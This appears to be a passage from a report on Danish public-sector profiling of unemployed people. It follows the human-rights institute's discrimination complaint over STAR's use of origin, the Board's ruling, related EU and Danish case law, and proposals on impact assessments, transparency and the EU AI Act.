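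The institute first had to show that origin meant ethnic origin. The EU Court identifies ethnic groups by shared features such as nationality, religion, language, culture, traditions and surroundings. The institute argued that Statistics Denmark's category combines a person's birthplace with the parents' birthplace and citizenship, and that "non-Western origin" and "non-Western ethnic origin" mean the same thing in ordinary usage. It also cited *Feryn* (2008), in which the EU Court found direct discrimination when an employer said publicly that he would not hire "foreigners", a term that covers many ethnic groups. STAR answered that it used origin only to sort people into broad categories, and that these categories did not identify anyone's ethnicity. The employment ministry had reached the same view in November 2019.

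The institute also argued that the profiling could lead to worse treatment. It called the practice stigmatising because it linked non-Western origin with an unwanted trait before a caseworker had met the person. Several job centres that tested the tool had dropped it for that reason. The flag could also lead to more frequent meetings and more work placements, and a person who failed to take part could lose their benefit. STAR replied that a targeted effort to get someone into work is basically a form of help, that the caseworker always made an overall professional assessment, and that the profiling result did not directly affect anyone's benefit.

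Early help is valuable to someone who would otherwise be unemployed for a year, but it is mostly an extra obligation for someone who would soon have found a job anyway. According to the training figures, a third of the people flagged were in the latter group. The institute accepted that job centres could use statistics about vulnerable groups to plan their general work, but objected to using them to decide what to offer an individual or require of them.

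The institute also disputed that people used the tool voluntarily. Jobnet asked them to fill in the questionnaire so that the job centre could handle their case as well as possible, but did not expressly say that they could decline or what their origin would be used for. STAR maintained that the entry page made clear that the tool was optional and described the data and the risk assessment. It also pointed out that half of newly unemployed people had not used the tool. Although this shows that people could decline, it does not show that those who filled in the questionnaire knew that.

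The institute argued that even real consent would not have been enough, because the act forbids agreements that weaken its protection and the European Court of Human Rights does not let people waive their right not to suffer ethnic discrimination. The Board's summary contains no separate reply from STAR to this argument. STAR held that origin was not the same as ethnic origin, and if that was correct, the profiling did not involve a right that people would have had to waive.

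Finally, the institute argued that STAR broke the law merely by asking for the information. The act forbids employers to request or use information about ethnic origin when they hire, and the institute argued that the same ban applies to those who refer people to jobs. STAR again answered that origin was not the same as ethnic origin. This was probably the institute's weakest argument, because the provision mentions employers and hiring, and applies to job centres only if it is read together with another provision.

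The ministry accepted that one variable, age, was protected. It considered the use of age lawful because the act exempts measures that promote employment, and the tool had a basis in employment law. Since it did not regard origin as protected, it did not have to consider whether the exemption would cover origin too. The institute objected that special treatment of this kind must be flexible, limited in time and clearly to the person's advantage. The exemption would have been an important part of the dispute if the Board had accepted origin as ethnic origin.

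### The Board's decision

The Board ruled against the institute on 29 April 2022, on the first step alone. It relied on *Jyske Finans*, in which the EU Court held in 2017 that a country of birth cannot by itself establish that someone belongs to a particular ethnic group. The case concerned a Danish citizen born in Bosnia who applied for a car loan with his Danish-born partner in 2009. The finance company asked him, but not his partner, for a copy of his passport or residence permit because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and a few associated countries. The Board itself had found ethnic discrimination in 2010 and awarded him 10,000 kroner.

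The Board concluded from this that origin, as STAR used it, did not by itself reveal ethnic origin, so the act's ban did not apply. It did not rule on whether flagged people received worse treatment, took part voluntarily or could consent.

The Board's reasoning is thin. It accepted STAR's account that origin referred only to a person's country of origin, although the institute had argued that the category combined several facts about the person and their parents. Eighteen months earlier, in the jobseeker's case, the Board had described "descendant of a non-Western immigrant" as information about ethnic origin. The Board did not mention that decision in its 2022 reasoning.

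Kammeradvokaten had been more cautious. Its note concerned only whether origin was sensitive data under the GDPR, and it warned that the case law was not yet clear. It argued that the tool's categories were too broad to identify an ethnic group, since people born in Australia, Japan and Sudan would all count as non-Western immigrants. (Its own list counts Australia as Western, but Japan and Sudan are enough for the argument.)

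Either side could have taken the decision to court, but by then STAR had closed the part of the tool that the institute objected to.

### The same category in housing law

The institute argued much the same point in a case about housing. Danish law required cuts in social family housing in areas where "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries" had made up more than half of the residents for five years and which also met at least two of four social criteria. The law did not require these cuts in areas with similar social problems but a smaller share of non-Western residents. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the rules, and the institute intervened on their side.

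The EU Court's judgment in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* (2025) undermines the Board's reasoning in two ways. The court repeated that neither country of birth nor nationality is enough alone, but said that both can count together with other factors. It described the non-Western category as a complex combination of a person's birthplace, the parents' birthplace and nationality, and the division of countries into Western and non-Western, as the Danish government had acknowledged in its submission. The court also cited *Feryn*, as the institute had done in 2020, and held that a category can concern ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups, which answers Kammeradvokaten's point about Japan and Sudan.

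The Danish version of the directive on ethnic equality refers to people of "a particular" ethnic origin in its definition of indirect discrimination. The institute and the European Commission also pointed out that several other language versions leave out the words "a particular". The EU Court agreed with them that a rule can be indirectly discriminatory without disadvantaging one single ethnic group.

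This does not mean that the institute should have won in 2022. The EU Court left it to the Danish courts to decide whether the housing law was based on ethnic origin and treated residents worse. It told them to consider the law's background, and lawmakers had written openly about ethnic origin and failed integration. STAR, by contrast, could argue that it used origin because origin predicted unemployment. The tenants also faced a greater risk of losing their homes, which is much more serious than extra meetings at a job centre. But the court accepted that an increased risk could count as worse treatment, and a flag from STAR's tool also increased a person's risk of facing further demands.

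Denmark's Supreme Court (Højesteret) then ruled against another group of tenants. In November 2026 it announced in *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026) that the housing act's use of the non-Western criterion was neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination. The tenants had received notice to leave the Nøjsomhed estate in Helsingør, according to B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026). They had waited six years for a final answer, according to Politiken's *En af de mest betændte sager i dansk boligpolitik er nu afgjort* (2026).

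The ruling on the housing act makes it harder to win a new complaint in Denmark about a profiling model's use of origin. It does not automatically decide such a complaint, because discrimination requires both a link to ethnic origin and a disadvantage, and a job-centre tool could differ from the housing act on either point.

### The government closes the statistical part

The government began restricting caseworkers' access to data on origin while the Board was still considering the complaint. On 22 March 2021 the employment minister, Peter Hummelgaard, wrote to parliament's employment committee that origin would stay in the model until the Board had ruled. The letter, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Om Institut for Menneskerettigheders klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet over herkomstoplysninger i profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2021), noted that the Data Protection Agency had found the tool compatible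 with the GDPR. But STAR was removing origin from the standard data that caseworkers saw about every unemployed person, so they would see it only if the person chose to use the tool. The minister also asked STAR to study how job centres used the tool and to re-evaluate its variables.

On 8 February 2022, almost three months before the Board's decision, the government told the committee that STAR had closed the statistical part. The minister gave the reasons in a later letter, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Afgørelse fra Ligebehandlingsnævnet og udtalelse fra Datatilsynet om profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2022). STAR's study had found that caseworkers mainly used the questionnaire and some people did not regard the statistical part as voluntary. The minister also cited purpose limitation and data minimisation. The minister did not cite discrimination, but the finding on voluntariness supports what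 the institute had argued in 2020. If caseworkers hardly used the risk assessment, it was also difficult to justify processing personal data to produce it.

The same letter, dated 24 June 2022, mentions no court case over the Board's decision. It reports an opinion from the Data Protection Agency on Asta, a profiling tool that the company Schultz had developed for several municipalities. On 18 May 2022 the agency concluded that municipalities needed a legal basis in national law to use it. The employment act let the minister set rules for a national tool, but STAR concluded that this provision did not directly permit municipalities to make and use their own. STAR asked Schultz and KL to comply.

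Some profiling of unemployed people remained lawful. Unemployment insurance funds in a pilot scheme could still use tools they had developed themselves, and the provision on a national tool remained. The draft law on AI from September 2026 might also give municipalities the legal basis they lacked for a tool like Asta, but a general permission to use AI would not settle whether the tool could use origin as a variable.

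## The rules the institute asked for and the government's response

STAR closed the statistical part of its tool, but this did not bind other authorities that wanted to build models, and the institute wanted rules that would. In October 2021, Akhtar and colleagues proposed changes to the acts on public administration, data protection and access to official documents. They also proposed that the justice ministry issue national guidance. None of the proposals deals only with discrimination, because the institute meant nearly all of them to protect against it.

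### Guidance, impact assessments and supervision

Danish administrative law is technology-neutral, so each authority must work out for itself how duties written for paper files apply to a model. Akhtar and colleagues expected this to lead to uneven practice and avoidable mistakes. They asked the justice ministry to write guidance together with the Data Protection Agency and the digitalisation agency. Among other things, the guidance would require authorities to retrain their models periodically on new data or give old data less weight.

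The guidance would also require an AI impact assessment, which the institute describes as a kind of checklist. An authority would carry it out before deciding to develop a model and repeat it during development and use, even if the model only supported caseworkers. It would have four parts:

- **Decision:** the legal basis and reasons for using the model, whether it supports or replaces a caseworker, whether it suits the task, and what the alternatives are.
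- **Risks:** the risk of unlawful or wrong decisions, discrimination and other harm to citizens' rights, compliance with data minimisation, the accuracy of the data, and what the authority will do about each risk.
- **Transparency:** whether people can find out how the model reaches its results.
- **Supervision and control:** who checks the model, and how.

The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, and the institute believes that profiling models always require one. But the GDPR does not specify what an assessment of a model must contain or require the authority to publish it. The assessment covers Danish administrative law only partly, if at all, and in practice authorities may consider little besides data protection. Under the institute's version, Gladsaxe would have had to consider at the start whether 117 known cases were enough to train a model.

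An authority that assesses its own model has an interest in the result, so someone else has to review the assessment. Courts, appeal bodies, the ombudsman, the Data Protection Agency and the Equal Treatment Board could each examine part of what an authority did, but in 2021 no rules provided for supervision of the models themselves. The institute wanted these bodies to work together more closely and authorities to report their assessments to one of them. It thought the ombudsman could take on part of the general supervision if it received money and technical staff. It did not want the expertise concentrated in one body, because a body that knows social law is better placed to spot an unlawful criterion in a social case.

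That is sensible, but divided supervision can leave gaps. The Data Protection Agency examined STAR's tool under the GDPR, and the Equal Treatment Board examined it under discrimination law. Neither was responsible for judging whether the tool was worth using when it missed most of the people who went on to become long-term unemployed.

### Full automation and matters of judgement

The institute wanted the Public Administration Act to set two limits on fully automated decisions. An authority would need express statutory permission to let a profiling model decide cases, and it could do so only under rules with unambiguous criteria. Akhtar and colleagues give three main reasons for the second limit.

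An authority that uses a predictive model must choose which kind of error it would rather make. STAR required a 60 per cent probability of long-term unemployment before its tool flagged anyone, because it considered a wrong flag worse than a missed case. Caseworkers also make mistakes, and the institute concedes that a model's may be easier to predict. But with a model, unlike with caseworkers, the authority decides in advance which group will bear more of the mistakes.

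Unusual cases are another difficulty. If a model sorts people into broad groups, it ignores differences that matter, but if the groups are very narrow, it learns coincidences from its training data. The law on examining a child's situation requires the municipality to consider the child's development, family, school, health, leisure and friendships as a whole. The factors that matter can differ from child to child, and nobody can list all the exceptions beforehand.

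Finally, a model may find correlations that are statistically reliable but make no sense to people. Citizens cannot predict their results from such a model, and the authority can hardly justify those results. The institute accepts such correlations in decision support as long as the authority has collected the data lawfully and a person makes the decision.

These reasons support the limit well, but it would have changed little in the four cases the institute studied, which all involved decision support. The institute thought decision support needed no separate statutory permission, because the ordinary requirement of a legal basis gave enough protection. The Data Protection Agency was stricter about personal data in its 2022 opinion on the job-centre tool Asta.

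The Danish parliament, Folketinget, can also get round the limit by rewriting the rules. Under a political agreement from 2018, it aims to make laws "digital-ready", which in practice means replacing judgement with objective criteria where possible. An authority could then automate decisions that used to require a caseworker. Clear criteria make decisions more predictable, but the institute warned that they can also prevent an authority from considering a citizen's circumstances.

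### Caseworkers who follow the model

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and to examine a case less thoroughly because the system has already assessed it. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish two forms, depending on when the caseworker sees the system's result. A caseworker who assesses the case first may adjust that assessment to fit the result (confirmation bias), while one who sees the result first may treat it as the starting point for everything else (anchoring). Giving the system too little weight is the opposite error, called aversion bias.

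The institute wanted the guidance to address the risk that a model meant to support caseworkers ends up controlling their decisions. An authority can test for this bias with control groups, for example by letting some caseworkers handle similar cases without the model. It can also tell staff how often the model is wrong, how it has rated other cases and what its result does and does not mean. The institute counts decisions as fully automated if people monitor the system but do not consider each decision.

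The danger varies with the task. Most of the Joint Data Unit's cases ended without a result, so caseworkers evidently did not treat every flag as proof. A caseworker's agreement with a forecast like STAR's is harder to interpret, because the caseworker cannot check at the time whether someone will be unemployed in six months.

The EU Court has since held, in *SCHUFA* (2023), that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. If the same reasoning applies within an authority, a decision-support tool that caseworkers rely on heavily may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if a caseworker makes the final decision.

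The other safeguard is hearing the citizen, which helps only if the answer can change the outcome. The institute wanted the guidance to say when and how an authority must involve the citizen and how the citizen's answer should be taken into account. Automated systems tend to collect the facts relevant to a typical case, so the citizen may be the only person who knows that something else matters.

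KY, a shared cash-benefit system that Danish municipalities introduced in 2020 and 2021, shows how a hearing can fail. It automatically sent some people letters inviting comments on a benefit cut that had no grounds, and if they did not reply, it produced a wrong decision. In some cases it reduced the benefit without sending a decision. Institut for Menneskerettigheder's *Rettigheder i den digitale velfærdsstat* (2023), an analysis of digital self-service, recounts the case from the ombudsman's investigation. KY was not a profiling model, but a wrong flag from such a model could do the same harm if it led to an automatic letter.

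### What citizens and the public can see

The institute distinguishes insight into how a model reached a result (algorithmic transparency) from information about the model's training data, quality and risks, use, and supervision (systemic transparency). A citizen who suspects that the model penalised foreign origin needs algorithmic transparency, while one who wants to know whether the authority used the wrong marital status needs systemic transparency. Citizens cannot know in advance which kind they will need.

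The first of the institute's four proposals concerns the reasons an authority gives for its decision. By law, these must include the main considerations behind any exercise of judgement, and a model's result can be one of them. The law is less clear when a model only selects people for investigation, since no case exists yet. Akhtar and colleagues wanted the reasons to always include the model's assessment, partly because the authority's reason for choosing one person over another can decide a discrimination case.

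The second rule would require authorities to tell citizens which of their data a model uses, whatever the purpose. The GDPR normally requires an authority to tell people when it reuses their data for a new purpose. The Danish Data Protection Act lets ministers permit reuse even for an incompatible purpose, and in those cases it removes the duty to inform unless the new purpose is control. During the passage of the act, the justice minister told Folketinget that this exception could make it possible to spread a solution inspired by Gladsaxe's model across the country. Such a model could thus have used a family's data without the family being told, whereas a person under benefit control would have been informed.

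The third rule the institute asked for is a right of access to information about a model's training, quality, use and supervision. The access act covers general instructions for handling cases and descriptions of databases, but it exempts many internal documents, and nobody had settled how these rules applied to models. Authorities may also withhold information to protect an investigation or a supplier's trade secrets. The institute accepted both grounds in specific cases, but not as a reason to refuse a general description of how a model works.

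The last rule the institute asked for is a public register of every profiling model that authorities use on citizens, including the impact assessments or extracts from them. Akhtar and colleagues point to Amsterdam and Helsinki, which opened registers in 2020 that describe each system's data, human control and safeguards against discrimination. Denmark's digitalisation agency had an overview of selected publicly funded AI projects, but not of all models in use.

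### Readable models and explained models

Publishing a model's details does not help much if nobody can understand them. Some models are interpretable, meaning they are simple enough for a person to follow from the data to the result. Others are so complex that even specialists need a separate method to describe what they do, which makes them explainable at best. Complex models often make fewer errors, so an authority may have to choose between greater accuracy and results that people can check.

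Accuracy and interpretability do not always conflict. Developers can limit how many variables a model uses, and in many cases the simpler model is just as accurate. An authority should therefore train both a simple and a complex model and compare them before it accepts one that nobody can interpret. Horsens did roughly this, and its simpler model made more errors than the complex one.

If the complex model really is better, Akhtar and colleagues describe three ways to explain it:

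- A graph can show how the average result changes when one variable changes. It is easy to read but says little about how variables work together.
- A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in a person's data that would have altered the result.
- A surrogate is a simple model that developers train to copy the complex one, including its mistakes. If it is simple enough to read, it may describe the original wrongly, and nobody can easily tell for whom.

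Several counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision, which weakens their appeal for letters to citizens. Suppose a model flags only immigrants over 56 who have applied for fewer than five jobs. The authority could truthfully tell a flagged person who had applied for four either that one more application would have changed the result or that being Danish would have. The first explanation sounds helpful but conceals the ground for a discrimination complaint.

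The institute concluded that authorities should aim for the most transparent model possible and justify their choice in the impact assessment. Some machine-learning researchers are stricter and would keep models that need a separate explanation out of important decisions. The stricter view seems better suited to burdensome decisions, because the law requires an authority to give the reasons it actually relied on, and a separate explanation only approximates them.

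The law on explanations has also changed since 2021. The institute read the GDPR as giving people a right to general information about how an automated decision system works, but not to an explanation of why it reached a particular result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

### The government's case and what followed

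The government has good reasons to want more AI in public administration. Innovationsfonden, a state research fund, estimated that AI could make Denmark 35 billion kroner richer a year. The institute acknowledges that automation can also make decisions faster and more uniform. Citizens also suffer when an overworked caseworker decides late or wrongly. In its 2019 national AI strategy, the government said that AI must not undermine trust between citizens and authorities and that its use in decisions should be fair, responsible and transparent. The institute complained that such principles did not specify what an authority had to do.

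The government is not known to have replied point by point to the 2021 recommendations, so the evidence of its response comes largely from the institute's later publications. In December 2023, the institute reported that the justice ministry's guidance on the Public Administration Act dated from 1986 and did not reflect digitalisation. There was also a short note on IT systems, which the institute considered superficial. The Data Protection Agency had published guidance on public authorities' use of AI in October 2023, but it covered data protection rather than administrative law as a whole.

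The 2023 analysis concerned people who are expected to use public services online. In a survey, a third of them felt at least somewhat challenged by digital technology, and 9 per cent disagreed that public self-service was easy to use. These figures do not concern profiling, but the institute again called for new guidance, mandatory impact assessments of citizens' rights with published results, and stronger supervision. It added a demand for a legal duty to involve the citizens concerned in developing a system.

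Two of the demands had changed. In 2021 the institute wanted guidance to require the impact assessments, but now it wanted a statute to require them and to set out what would happen if an authority skipped one. It also wanted the digitalisation agency, which already checked the accessibility of public websites, to supervise whether digital services protected citizens' rights. The institute argued that this agency had overall responsibility for digitalisation, but that also counts against the choice, because the agency would be supervising a development it leads. In 2021 the institute had endorsed the Council of Europe's view that supervisors should be independent of those they supervise.

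In May 2023 parliament's digitalisation committee highlighted a proposal to require authorities to publish an impact assessment before deciding to start a digital project, and asked the ministry to consider how to meet it. A political agreement on digital inclusion instead set aside 54.5 million kroner for measures such as guidance, training and making it easier for relatives to help. These measures help citizens cope with the systems but place no new duties on the authorities that build them.

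The institute returned to transparency in its annual report to parliament, *Menneskerettigheder i Danmark 2024* (Institut for Menneskerettigheder, 2025). In its latest digital strategy, the government wanted Denmark to lead in the use of AI. The institute replied that authorities should first make sure people can see how a model was developed and trained, what its assessments are based on, and what its quality and risks are. It cited the troubled property valuations as a warning about leaving casework to AI.

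The institute also criticised the police's use of facial recognition in investigations, which Folketinget had approved in 2024. It wanted a clear and precise legal basis with strict conditions, because widespread surveillance of public places can deter people from speaking and assembling freely. That demand goes further than its 2021 position on decision support, presumably because facial recognition can affect everyone who passes a camera.

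### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses some of the same issues for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential public benefits and services, or to reduce or reclaim them.

| The institute's demand in 2021 | Danish follow-up | Duty under the AI Act for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| National guidance | Partly met: guidance on data protection, 2023 | No guidance on Danish administrative law |
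| Early, repeated and published impact assessments | No general statutory duty by December 2023 | Assessment before first use, with updates; a summary goes into an EU database |
| Stronger supervision | No general supervision of digital services' legal certainty by December 2023 | National supervisors, to whom people can complain |
| Full automation only with express permission and clear criteria | The 2026 draft law would give a general legal basis for AI | No such limit |
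| Rules on automation bias and hearings | No known response | Trained human overseers who are aware of automation bias; no right to a hearing |
| Reasons that include the model's assessment | No known response | Explanation of the system's role in certain adverse decisions |
| Notice of the data used | No known response | Notice that the authority uses the system, but not of each piece of data |
| Access to information on training and quality | The institute still asked for openness in 2025 | Some information in the EU database |
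| Public register of all models | No known response | Registration of use, partly non-public for police and migration |

The Act meets one of the institute's objections to the Commission's 2021 draft, which was that citizens had no way to complain to the supervisors. It also requires more of authorities than the draft did, since public bodies must assess how the systems they use affect fundamental rights, a duty that developers have in other forms. But its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Udbetaling Danmark's hand-written search patterns may therefore fall outside the Act, even though they select people for control in much the same way as a machine-learning model. The institute's proposed register would also have included profiling models that the Act does not class as high-risk.

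The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, also gave authorities more time by postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Danish citizens must rely mainly on the GDPR and the administrative law that the institute wanted to make more specific.

The Act could also give the institute better access to information than it had in 2021. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the ban on discrimination, can demand the documentation for a high-risk system and, if that is not enough, ask the supervisors to organise a technical test. The institute is a natural candidate for these powers because it is an equality body, but it has them only if Denmark names it on its official list.
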